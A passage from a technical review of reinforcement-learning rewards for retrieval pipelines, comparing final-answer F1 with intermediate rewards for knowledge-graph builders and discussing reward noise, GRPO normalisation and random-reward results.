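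High variance was a good sign in those tasks because most of it was useful. The experiments on FrozenLake tested what happens when it isn't, by adjusting how often the player slips in a random direction. The filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% to 100%, because luck then explained much of the variance. A filter of this kind measures only total variance, so if it were applied to a graph builder with an F1 reward, it would favour questions whose answers vary most in wording as readily as questions whose graphs really differ.

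### What dividing by the standard deviation does to noise

GRPO makes the problem worse by magnifying small differences in reward. It divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, a group whose rewards differ slightly would produce a slight update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the effect for a group of eight in which seven rewards are equal and one is higher. The higher one gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, whatever the size of the gap. A group with one correct answer and seven failures therefore gets the same advantages as a group with one F1 score of 0.82 and seven of 0.80.

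The damage is greatest when all the graphs are equally good, as in the *Anna Karenina* example, because the standard deviation is then all noise. Chance sets the signs of the advantages, and they are just as large with noise of 0.003 as with noise of 0.3. When the graphs do differ in quality, as in the example with a useful spread of 0.1 and a noise spread of 0.3, the rewards are divided by the total spread of 0.316. The useful part of a typical advantage shrinks to about a third of what it would be without noise, and the rest is noise.

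*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers one remedy, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own. A group's weight in the update then depends on its share of the batch's reward variance, so a group with tiny differences has a tiny effect. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. Both help when the noise is small compared with the real differences in other groups, but they can't help much when a final-answer score's noise is as large as those differences, because neither reduces the weight of noise that large.

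Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, whose scores are continuous and imprecise. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' replies to the same instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The division made little difference in mathematics, where a program checked each answer and the reward was either 0 or 1. These results fit their explanation that dividing amplifies noise, though they didn't measure how much of the variance in the reward model's scores was noise.

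There is also a good argument for dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt's reward variance limits how quickly the slope of its objective can change. When the variance is low, the slope changes slowly, so training can safely take a larger step, and the division enlarges the step on those prompts. The paper proves that the division makes training converge faster. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the benefit was strongest in the middle of training and levelled off later. The proof assumes deterministic rewards, exact gradients and no interference between prompts, so it doesn't justify the division when the reward is noisy.

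GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how the warning about low variance applies. If rewards vary little because the gaps between outputs are small, GRPO largely fixes the problem by removing the scale, so the squeezed reward in the Pythia experiment might have done better under GRPO than under RLOO. This works only if the reward has almost no noise, because even slight noise obscures small gaps. GRPO helps less if rewards vary little because good outputs are rare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the GRPO update is on average still proportional to the standard deviation, which approaches zero as successes become rare.

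### A reward that collapsed: chest X-ray reports

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) is a clear case of engineers blaming high variance. They trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays and considered three rewards, each of which compares the model's report with a radiologist's. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. CheXpert F1 uses an automatic labeller to extract 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, from both reports and compares the lists. RadGraph F1 compares the medical terms in the two reports and the relations between them.

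When Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 images, CheXpert F1, a clinical score, varied widely within the groups of four. Every time they trained on it, the model collapsed early, which they attribute to high-variance gradients. They chose BLEU-4 as the reward instead. Although BLEU-4 doesn't measure clinical accuracy, training on it raised the CheXpert F1 of the finished reports from 0.474 to 0.506.

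High variance can't be the whole explanation, because the method divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes the rewards' scale. Noise is a plausible cause. If the radiologist's report has a single finding, one phrase that the labeller reads differently can move the score from 1 to 0. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these chance differences into full-size updates.

The paper's own figures are evidence against noise being the only cause, though. Before training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was above or below its group's average. If CheXpert F1 had been mostly random, they would have agreed about half the time. The training set-up was also fragile in general, since training with BLEU-4 as the reward also collapsed early when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was removed. And a reward that checks only a list of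 findings doesn't penalize bad writing, so it could ruin a model's reports even without noise. The case does show that a wide spread in a reward isn't a reason to choose it, but what went wrong is still unclear.

A reward with low variance can also fail if it ranks outputs in the wrong order. RadGraph F1 scores were fairly stable within groups, but a garbled string of repeated medical words scored 0.75, while a fluent, correct report scored 0.50. A model trained with RadGraph F1 as its reward reached a CheXpert F1 of only 0.480.

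### When added noise speeds up training

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) sped up training by deliberately adding random noise to the reward. Their tasks were mostly mathematics problems with rewards that take only a few values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They added a small random number to each reward before computing the GRPO advantages. In the simplest version, this number was drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05. Models trained this way for 1,000 steps did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO for 9,000. With similar training time, normally distributed noise of the same spread raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.0% under ordinary GRPO to 52.6%.

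The amount of noise explains part of this. Noise between −0.05 and 0.05 has a variance of about 0.0008. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the 0/1 rewards have a variance of about 0.11, so more than 99% of the total variance still comes from correctness. With noise ten times as wide, that share falls to about 57%, and Wei and colleagues found that performance suffered at that level. The noise made no visible difference when they replaced the 0/1 reward with a continuous one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that adding noise would improve a reward like F1, which already takes many values and may be mostly noise.

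Tied groups are harder to explain. Their rewards now differ only by noise, which GRPO scales up into full-size random updates. These should be useless at best, yet the method beat dynamic sampling, which discards those groups. Wei and colleagues suggest that random updates keep the model exploring when it would otherwise get no update from these groups. They also cite the theorem of Razin and colleagues, arguing that noise raises reward variance and so lowers the minimum training time. This argument fails because the theorem concerns rewards that are fixed functions of the output, and fresh noise with an average of zero leaves every output's average reward unchanged. *ReDit* includes a proof that the noise doesn't alter the average gradient either. The speed-up may well be real, but it can't come from better information about which outputs are good, because the noise contains none.

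### Learning from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is *entirely* random. Wu and colleagues trained two models with correct rewards and with random ones, and tested them on mathematics and on several kinds of logic problem. These are some of the accuracies they measured, in per cent:

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
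| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH reasoning tasks | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |

Random rewards have no useful variance, so by the account given here they shouldn't teach a model anything. Wu and colleagues explain the gains from random rewards by what the model could already do, which they measured by sampling several answers to each problem and checking whether at least one was right. When the samples often included a right answer, almost any training brought out the skill. When they rarely did, random rewards usually did nothing or made the model worse, while correct rewards still worked. One exception was SynLogic, a set of puzzles Qwen could hardly do at first. Random rewards raised its score from 1.5% to 10.2%, and correct rewards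 raised it to 42.6%.

A rival explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. But neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles, and random rewards still helped both models on those puzzles.

The correct rewards did better in all five rows, so noise still hurts even when a model can improve despite it. But because models can improve despite noise, a rising score is weaker evidence that the reward is working. Most language models can already write a passable search query, and a query rewriter trained on a noisy F1 might improve for the same reason that Qwen improved on random rewards. Training a second copy on random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the F1 reward.

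## What happened when both rewards were tried on one component?

The most direct way to compare the two rewards is to train the same component once on the F1 of the final answer and once on an intermediate reward. Tsang and colleagues did this with their graph builder. Training on the intermediate reward gave better results on average with all five retrievers they tried, though its lead is less complete than their wording suggests.

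### One training step

Each training example consists of a question, a reference answer and a handful of documents. The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and need facts from more than one document. The builder writes triples for each document in turn. Together, the triples form a small graph for that question, which the frozen retriever then searches. Tsang and colleagues trained with GRPO but left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, to save memory and computation.

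They trained a separate builder for each of their two retrievers. The builder for the triple retriever is trained with the deducibility reward, R_C, and is given only relevant documents. The triple retriever follows up to three links from the names in the question and, by design, ignores similarity of meaning, so the reward depends on whether the graph's links connect the right things. The prompt tells the judge not to rely on outside knowledge.

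For the passage retriever, the builder's reward is passage recall, which Tsang and colleagues call R_I. They adapted this retriever from HippoRAG 2, which ranks passages by running the Personalized PageRank algorithm over a graph. Here the documents include a distractor, the unneeded passage that most resembles the question.

R_C is 0 or 1, and R_I can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 on a question that needs two passages, so tied groups must be common. F1 takes many more values and probably ties less often, but it requires more compute. With Tsang and colleagues' answer prompt, the answer writer reasons step by step before it replies, whereas R_C requires one word from a judge and R_I requires no generated text.

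### Gains over an untrained builder

For the tests, each builder made one large graph from a collection of documents, and a frozen Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,000 questions from each of five question sets. Three of the five test retrievers return triples. Subgraph collects those within one link of the names in the question, Triples picks the ten closest in meaning to the question, and Think-on-Graph (ToG) follows the most promising links for up to three steps. The other two, HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2, each return five passages. None of the five exactly matches the retriever used in training, so the tests also measure whether a graph that is better for one retriever is also better for others.

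Across four builder models, five retrievers and five question sets, builders trained with the intermediate rewards had a higher F1 than the same models untrained in 98 of 100 comparisons. Weaker models gained the most. Llama-3.2-3B's average with ToG rose from 24.32 to 34.01, while the largest average gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.97 points.

One test question asks which of two films, *The Goose Woman* and *You Can No Longer Remain Silent*, had the director who died first. When ToG used the untrained builder's graph, it retrieved the town where one director died and the fact that the other, Clarence Brown, was an American film director. It retrieved both directors' dates of death from the trained builder's graph.

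The Llama models needed a correction to the reward. They tended to write the same triple again and again, sometimes until they reached the limit on output length, and neither R_C nor R_I lowers the score for repeats. Tsang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

repetition = (triples written − distinct triples) / triples written

reward = R − λ × repetition, or 0 if repetition is above 0.3

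Here R is either R_C or R_I, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A list of ten triples with eight distinct ones has a repetition of 0.2, which slightly lowers its reward. If only six are distinct, the reward is zero, however useful those six are. Some of the large gains for Llama may come from this penalty, since a builder that stopped repeating itself would have room for more facts.

In two further experiments, Tsang and colleagues varied the judge and the training method. They trained with judges of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the larger one generally gave a better signal. They also tried RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which samples graphs in advance, keeps those with high rewards and trains the builder to imitate them. On Qwen2.5-7B, RAFT, like GRPO, clearly beat the untrained builder. GRPO did better than RAFT with four of the five retrievers, and RAFT was slightly ahead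 with the fifth, ToG. Since both methods worked, the intermediate rewards evidently pick out better graphs, and much of their benefit doesn't depend on GRPO.

### F1 against the intermediate rewards

To compare the two rewards directly, Tsang and colleagues trained two more Qwen2.5-7B builders with the final answer's F1 score as the reward. The table shows average F1 scores over the five question sets. The intermediate reward is R_C in the first three rows and R_I in the last two.

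| Retriever | Untrained | F1 reward | Intermediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph | 34.87 | 34.89 | 37.23 |
| Triples | 37.96 | 35.71 | 39.38 |
| ToG | 38.31 | 39.85 | 41.28 |
| HippoRAG | 47.53 | 47.08 | 48.88 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 48.32 | 46.83 | 49.80 |

Builders trained with the F1 reward scored 1.4 to 3.7 points lower than those trained with intermediate rewards, and with three retrievers they did worse than untrained builders. This happened even though the test also measured F1, which should have favoured them. Tsang and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the reward, and the F1 training curve was indeed volatile, with no clear upward trend.

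The F1 reward still helped with ToG, raising the average by 1.54 points over the untrained builder. According to the caption to the results for triple retrievers, R_C "consistently outperforms" F1, but the F1-rewarded builder did better with ToG on HotpotQA (45.19 against 44.68) and on 2WikiMultihopQA (51.10 against 50.20). Among the passage retrievers, it beat the R_I-rewarded builder with HippoRAG on Natural Questions (39.66 against 38.80) and on MuSiQue (28.68 against 26.97). Over all 25 pairings of a retriever with a question set, the builder trained with an intermediate reward scored higher in 19 and the F1-rewarded builder in six. The F1-rewarded builder beat the untrained builder in nine pairings, while the builders trained with intermediate rewards beat it in all 25.

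Much of the gap comes from one question set, PopQA, which asks simple questions about named people and things. The F1-rewarded builders trailed by 4 to 6 points on PopQA with every retriever. Without PopQA, R_C's average lead with ToG shrinks from 1.43 points to 0.31.

Among the triple retrievers, both rewards helped most with ToG, less with Subgraph and least with Triples. The training retriever followed links for three steps, as ToG does, while Triples ignores links and matches each triple separately. F1 may therefore have helped with ToG because training on either reward taught the builder to write well-connected graphs. R_C may also have added a more general improvement that F1 did not, but nobody has tested either explanation.

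For the two passage retrievers, Tsang and colleagues also measured how many of the needed passages appeared among the five returned:

| Retriever | Untrained | F1 reward | R_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 75.25% | 75.12% | 77.22% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 76.69% | 75.88% | 78.56% |

They conclude that the F1 reward hurt retrieval, which is a strong claim to base on drops of 0.13 and 0.81 points, especially since most of the second drop comes from 2WikiMultihopQA alone. A safer conclusion is that training on F1 left retrieval roughly unchanged.

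Training the builder with the F1 reward changed answer F1 much more than passage recall. With HippoRAG on 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained builder's recall was within 0.2 points of the untrained builder's, but its answer F1 was 3.4 points lower. On MuSiQue, recall rose by half a point and answer F1 by 2.7. The graph can affect these answers only through which passages the retriever returns and in what order, so the changes in F1 must come from the order, from the unneeded passages, or from retrieval succeeding on different questions. If average F1 over 1,000 questions can change that much while recall hardly changes, the F1 of a single answer is a poor guide to which of two graphs is the better index.

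### What the rewards did to the graphs

Tsang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, assess how accurate the triples were (precision) and how much of the source text they covered (recall). They also counted the triples and the different relations, such as "directed by", that each builder used. These are the averages for the Qwen2.5-7B builders over four collections of documents:

| Builder | Precision | Recall | Triples per document | Distinct relations |
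|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 92.9% | 8.56 | 23,139 |
| Trained on R_C | 96.6% | 96.7% | 8.27 | 30,627 |
| Trained on R_I | 98.6% | 94.4% | 7.54 | 21,752 |

R_C favoured recall and R_I favoured precision, which fits how each reward works. Under R_C, one missing fact can make the answer impossible to deduce, while an extra triple usually does no harm. Under R_I, a misleading triple can cause retrieval of a wrong passage in place of a right one.

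Both rewards also improved accuracy and coverage, which neither measures directly, so the builders don't seem to have raised their scores by making worse graphs. The difference between the rewards is less clear in the 3-billion-parameter builder, where R_C gave higher precision on MuSiQue's documents, R_I gave higher recall on Wikipedia, and both made the graphs longer instead of shorter. The assessment doesn't include the F1-rewarded builders, so it can't show whether their triples got worse or just failed to improve.

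### How much the comparison proves

All 25 pairings come from four trained builders, two for F1 and one for each intermediate reward. Tsang and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds and no error bars. If one of the F1 runs happened to produce a weak builder, every table row that depends on it is too low. Counting 19 wins out of 25 therefore makes the evidence look more independent than it is.

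The choice of test questions also adds chance variation. If the F1 scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is plausible when many are near 0 or 1, an average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The error in the difference between two builders is probably somewhat smaller, because they answer the same questions. The F1 reward's six wins range from 0.05 to 1.71 points, so chance could explain most of them. Chance is less likely to explain the intermediate rewards' largest wins, which reach 6.2 points.

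Unlike an F1 reward, R_I also relies on annotations of which passages are needed to answer each question. A builder trained on R_I therefore gets both a less noisy reward and extra information about the right evidence, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A team without such annotations can't count on the HippoRAG results.

The comparison with R_C is cleaner because R_C and F1 use the same labels (a question and its reference answer). The judges that Tsang and colleagues compared were also no larger than the answer writer, so the judge isn't a source of superior knowledge. R_C still beat F1 with all three triple retrievers, so this comparison is better evidence that removing noise helps.

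A better end-task reward might have closed the gap. Jiang and colleagues gained about nine points in *s3* by scoring final answers with a judge instead of exact match, and AutoGraph-R1's comparison includes no such run. AutoGraph-R1's answer prompt also tells the model to use its own knowledge when the graph is insufficient. If the F1 runs used that prompt, they rewarded graphs for answers that came from the model's memory. A stricter prompt or averaging over several answers might have removed some of this noise. The lack of a drift penalty could matter too, since the chest X-ray model in *REVA-PO* collapsed without one even on its better reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence against plain token F1 as the reward for this builder, but much weaker evidence against final-answer rewards in general.

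### A follow-up with images and tables

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMKG-R1*, came closest to repeating the test. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text, to build graphs from passages, pictures and tables. They argue that answer scores can hide errors in the graph. For example, a graph may record a company's profit wrongly but its revenue correctly. When a question asks for the profit, the revenue triple can still lead the retriever to the original chart, where the answer writer reads the right figure, so the answer score rewards the graph despite the error. The error does damage later, when someone asks for the revenue of the company with that profit.

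Their main reward is a graded form of deducibility. A graph scores 1 if the retrieved triples alone give a complete and correct line of reasoning, 0.5 if they don't but the triples and images together can support the answer, and 0 if even together they can't. When all four graphs in a group score 0.5, or all score 1, a second reward is based on the accuracy and coverage of one source's triples. The F1-rewarded builder received neither reward, but both builders were rewarded for valid, usable output.

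A separate judge model marked the final answers as right or wrong, so F1 no longer had the advantage of being the test measure. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test set and retriever | Untrained | F1 reward | Intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, dense | 33.75 | 35.83 | 38.13 |
| MMQA, subgraph | 29.58 | 29.79 | 33.96 |
| MMQA, hybrid | 40.83 | 38.54 | 42.50 |
| MMDocRAG, dense | 67.12 | 71.17 | 72.07 |
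| MMDocRAG, subgraph | 63.96 | 64.41 | 65.32 |
| MMDocRAG, hybrid | 66.67 | 68.02 | 68.92 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, dense | 40.65 | 40.43 | 41.29 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, subgraph | 40.65 | 41.08 | 41.51 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, hybrid | 41.94 | 42.15 | 42.37 |

The intermediate rewards did best in all nine rows, which agrees with AutoGraph-R1. But the F1 reward also improved on the untrained builder in seven of the nine, much more often than it did with text graphs.

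Several of the intermediate rewards' leads over F1 amount to only a few questions. The MMDocRAG percentages are all multiples of 1/222, which suggests a test set of 222 questions and a lead of two questions with each retriever. By the same arithmetic, the leads on MMLongBench-Doc are four, two and one out of 465 questions. Only the MMQA leads, of 11, 20 and 19 out of 480 questions, are large enough to take seriously, and Wu and colleagues report no repeat runs either.

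Wu and colleagues cite the fall on MMQA with hybrid retrieval, from 40.83% to 38.54%, as a sign that answer-based rewards can mislead. In their own results, though, whether the F1 reward seemed to help or hurt depended on which model wrote the answers. When Qwen3-VL-32B replaced the 8-billion-parameter version on the same questions, the F1-rewarded builder beat the untrained one with hybrid retrieval, by 46.46% to 43.96%. The intermediate rewards led with the larger model as well, at 48.96%.

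The follow-up is a less controlled comparison than R_C against F1 in one respect, because the judge that computed the intermediate rewards had 32 billion parameters and the usual answer writer had 8 billion. The builder was therefore learning from a stronger model's scores. Some of the builder's lead also came from having an additional reward, since accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues removed the check on individual sources. Replacing the three-level deducibility score with a yes-or-no one generally lowered accuracy further. In training without the source check, the three-level score left a larger share of groups with some difference in reward than the yes-or-no score did.

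### Other graph-building systems

Reports from other projects in 2026 reach different conclusions. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents to build graphs of evidence for their conclusions, found that a reward on the final answer alone was too coarse because it could favour long, redundant derivations over shorter ones that were equally correct. The paper describes failures seen in training but does not include a measured comparison like the one Tsang and colleagues made.

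*SAGE* (2026) trained a model that writes a graph-shaped memory and compared several rewards, none of which was best on every measure. Training with a reward labelled RL-F1 raised recall to 0.881, from 0.818 with pretraining only, but lowered deducibility from 0.510 to 0.497. Finding the supporting material apparently didn't guarantee that it was organised well enough to yield an answer. A mixture of rewards that included feedback from a frozen answer writer gave the highest deducibility, 0.526, with precision of 0.832 and recall of 0.874. The differences in deducibility are small, but they suggest that a signal from the answer can add something that a retrieval measure doesn't capture.

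*EvoGraph-R1* (2026) relies more heavily on the answer. It trains an agent that searches and edits a graph, using a reward that combines a score for well-formed steps, a term for efficiency and the answer's word overlap with the reference answer. The agent earns credit for a correct answer only if its steps also follow the required format. This agent sees the question while it works on the graph, whereas the builder in AutoGraph-R1 writes its triples before any question arrives, so this agent's choices affect the rewarded answer more directly.

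## When does an end-task score work well as the reward?

In AutoGraph-R1, graph builders trained on the F1 of the final answer did worse than those trained on intermediate rewards. Several other upstream components have still learned from answer scores, usually with some protection against noise, such as questions that the answer writer can't answer from memory or a scoring rule that ignores wording. The case for an end-task reward is stronger when the model being trained writes the answer itself, because it can then learn the wording that scores well.

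### Upstream components that learned from answer scores

The idea is older than the current search agents. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a small model, T5-large, to turn questions into search queries for the Bing search engine. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and both Bing and ChatGPT stayed frozen. The rewriter first imitated queries by ChatGPT that had led to correct answers, then trained with PPO on this reward, less a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

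reward = exact match + a × F1 + b × hit

Here a and b are weights, and hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. The hit term is an intermediate reward, so this early success can't be credited to end-task rewards alone. The same paper also tested a reward based only on exact match, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each answer is one of four options, so its wording can't vary. With Vicuna-13B writing the answers, the trained rewriter beat plain retrieval, which searches with the original question, by 0.6 to 4.1 points in all four subject groups. It beat queries from ChatGPT without further training in two groups and lost to them in the other two.

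When Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher in *s3*, a frozen Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered each question from the documents the searcher selected. The reward, which they call Gain Beyond RAG, is the accuracy of that answer minus the accuracy the same model gets with plain retrieval. The subtracted accuracy is the same for every attempt at a question, so it works only as a baseline. They trained only on questions that plain retrieval got wrong, for which the subtracted accuracy is 0, so the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

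In the second training stage of *QAgent*, a frozen 3-billion-parameter model writes the answers. The search agent earns 1 if that model's answer contains the reference answer, plus 0.5 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the agent's own transcript. The added 0.5 makes this a mixed reward too.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the memory manager in *Memory-R1* with exact match alone, the strictest score. The manager keeps notes on a long conversation between two people. For each new piece of information, it adds, updates or deletes a note, or does nothing. A frozen answer writer then answers a question from the notes. In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained manager deleted the notes about Buddy, while the trained one combined the information about both dogs in a single note. Yan and colleagues also trained an answer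 writer, but separately, so that a change in the score could come only from the part being trained.

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents MMOA-RAG, which trains a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer writer together and keeps only the retriever fixed. The three trained parts share the weights of one Llama-3-8B-Instruct model and one reward, the F1 score of the final answer.

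| Trained part | Frozen in training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter (Ma and colleagues) | Bing, ChatGPT | Plain retrieval | Exact match on HotpotQA, 30.5% to 34.4% |
| Searcher (Jiang and colleagues) | Retriever, Qwen2.5-14B | Plain retrieval | Lenient accuracy on six question sets, 51.1% to 58.9% |
| Search agent, second stage (*QAgent*) | Retriever, Qwen2.5-3B | Agent after first stage | Answers containing the reference, five question sets, 26.6% to 29.2% |
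| Memory manager (Yan and colleagues) | Answer writer | Untrained pipeline | Answers a judge model accepted, 47.8% to 59.9% |
| Rewriter, selector and answer writer (MMOA-RAG) | Retriever | Same system after supervised training | F1 on HotpotQA, 44.7 to 48.3 |

The result for Jiang and colleagues has Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers. The one for Yan and colleagues is for a manager trained with GRPO, which also raised F1 from 26.7 to 33.1. (Their text swaps F1 with another word-overlap score, BLEU-1, in this experiment, and the figures here follow the order in their main table.)

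### What kept the noise down

The clearest evidence about wording comes from *s3*, where the same searcher succeeded or failed depending on the scoring rule. With exact match as the reward, it scored lower than plain retrieval with no trained searcher: 50.5% against 51.1% on general questions, and 70.3% against 74.6% on medical questions. A reward can thus come directly from the final answer, which is what the user cares about, and still teach an upstream component nothing useful.

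Exact match did work for the memory manager, whose answer writer was told to reply in fewer than five or six words. That limit can't have removed all the noise. In the untrained pipeline, the judge accepted 47.8% of the answers but their average F1 was only 26.7, so many correct answers must have differed from the reference in wording. The manager may have learned anyway because much of what it needed was one simple habit. In both of the conversations that Yan and colleagues print as examples, the untrained manager deleted notes that were still true, and the trained one updated them. Deleting true notes consistently lowers the score on many questions, so even a noisy reward can reveal the fault. The differences between two reasonable knowledge graphs are usually much subtler.

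The memory manager's questions also had the advantage of being about details of the speakers' lives, such as how many dogs Andrew has, which no answer writer could have learned from an encyclopedia. The manager also got its reward soon after its decision, because each training example combined one turn of the conversation, notes on the earlier turns and a question linked to that turn. A graph builder, by contrast, writes a long list of triples before it gets a single score.

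It is harder to keep the answer writer from relying on memory when questions are about public facts. Jiang and colleagues filtered the questions, and choosing a weaker answer writer may also help. *QAgent* compared frozen models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters as the source of the reward. Training was more stable with the larger model, but the smaller one gave better results overall. *QAgent* suggests that when a small model can answer correctly, the documents must have contained enough information. A large model can more often supply missing information from memory, which hides poor retrieval.

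Other precautions dealt with plainly bad outputs. MMOA-RAG started from supervised training and then subtracted 0.5 from the rewriter's reward for writing more than four sub-questions, 1 from the selector's for repeating a document or breaking the format, and 0.5 from the answer writer's for writing too long an answer. The selector could output only document numbers, the word "Document" and commas, so it had much less to explore by trial and error.

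### Did the components learn to search, or to please one answer writer?

The searcher trained in *s3* also helped answer writers it had not trained with, so there is little sign that it learned the quirks of the model that supplied its rewards. Replacing plain retrieval with this searcher raised lenient accuracy by 7.0 points with the 14-billion-parameter answer writer used in training, 7.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 7.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. *QAgent*'s second stage produced a gain of 2.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter answer writer used in training and 2.1 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

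Only some of these gains come from training on answers. A searcher that works in several rounds has an advantage over plain retrieval even without training. IRCoT, which only prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching, reached 54.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, so perhaps five points of *s3*'s 7.8-point gain are due to reinforcement learning. *QAgent* doesn't report how a longer first stage would have performed. With a Llama model, training both the memory manager and the answer writer to imitate GPT-5 gave an F1 of 42.8, between PPO's 41.1 and GRPO's 45.0.

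In MMOA-RAG, the answer writer may account for much of the improvement. Joint training on F1 added 3.6 points on HotpotQA for the full system, 3.9 for a version without the rewriter and 2.9 for a version without the selector. All three versions trained the answer writer, and training an extra upstream part hardly changed the gain. On AmbigQA, a set of mostly single-step questions, the version that did not train the answer writer had the slowest rise in reward and the worst test result. These results fit the idea that F1 works better as a reward for the model that words the answer than for the parts before it, but they could also occur if the answer writer simply had the most room to improve.

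These projects also don't show that an answer score beats an intermediate reward, because none of them trained the same component on both. Jiang and colleagues come closest by comparing their searcher, *s3*, with DeepRetrieval, a query writer trained on retrieval measures such as recall. With Claude 3 Haiku answering, *s3* reached 58.9% and DeepRetrieval 52.3%. However, DeepRetrieval used BM25, an older keyword-matching search method, while *s3* used a stronger neural retriever. DeepRetrieval gained 8.2 points over plain retrieval with BM25, and *s3* gained 7.8 over plain retrieval with its neural retriever. DeepRetrieval also used a smaller model and wasn't trained on multi-step questions. The figures therefore don't support the claim that recall is disconnected from answer quality and so makes a poor reward.

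The strongest practical argument for the answer score is that it requires few training examples and no labels for which passages a question needs or which notes a memory manager should keep. The memory manager learned from only 152 questions, and the *s3* searcher trained on about 2,400 examples in 20 steps. Each *s3* step took 5.7 minutes, compared with 1.8 for Search-R1, because a frozen model had to write and check an answer for every attempt. But Search-R1 needed about 2,100 steps, so its whole run took 3,780 minutes, compared with 114 for *s3*.

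### A retrieval bonus for a model that writes its own answers

For answer-writing models, researchers have tested directly whether extra credit for retrieval improves on the answer score. Jin and colleagues, in their empirical study of search agents, began with exact match plus credit for using the right format. They then added a bonus of 0.1 if the retrieved text contained the reference answer, but only when the agent's own answer was wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rewards were:

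| Final answer | Format | Reference found in retrieved text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes or no | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes or no | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes or no | 0 |

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with two algorithms and measured average exact match over seven question sets:

| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
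|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the average in three of the four cases, and a larger bonus further harmed the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Jin and colleagues conclude that the answer score already encourages good queries and that retrieval rewards are unnecessary.

Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because this bonus is a crude measure of retrieval. To answer the question about the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, the agent first has to find out who directed the film, but a page that names Steven Spielberg earns nothing unless it also contains the word "Cincinnati". A page about Cincinnati's baseball team would earn the full bonus. The bonus also doesn't distinguish an agent that found the evidence from one that guessed correctly from memory,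 since both get a reward of 1. And because only wrong answers receive the bonus, it narrows the gap between a right answer and a wrong one from 0.8 to 0.7. Rewards that target retrieval more closely have since produced better results.

The size of the harm is uncertain too. The smaller model had the largest drop when trained with PPO, scoring lower on all seven question sets, but it improved on four of the seven when trained with GRPO. Jin and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so one poor training run could account for most of the average loss.

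The format credit, also an intermediate reward, had a much larger effect. Adding it to exact match raised the average for the 3-billion-parameter base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) from 0.303 to 0.389 with PPO, and for the 7-billion-parameter base model from 0.350 to 0.420 with GRPO. It helped base models in five of six settings, but instruction-tuned models in only three of six. An answer score seems to be enough once a model can reliably call the search engine. Before that, most attempts fail for reasons that the answer score doesn't distinguish.

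### Sharing out credit for the answer

An agent that makes three searches and then answers gets one score for the whole attempt. Zhao and colleagues tested whether dividing the credit more finely helps. They compared four methods on the same 9,000 training questions, with GRPO as the common framework:

- Search-R1 gives every token the same advantage, based on exact match.
- GiGPO finds similar situations in different attempts and compares what the agent did next in each.
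- Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches.
- IGPO rewards each search for how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the reference answer.

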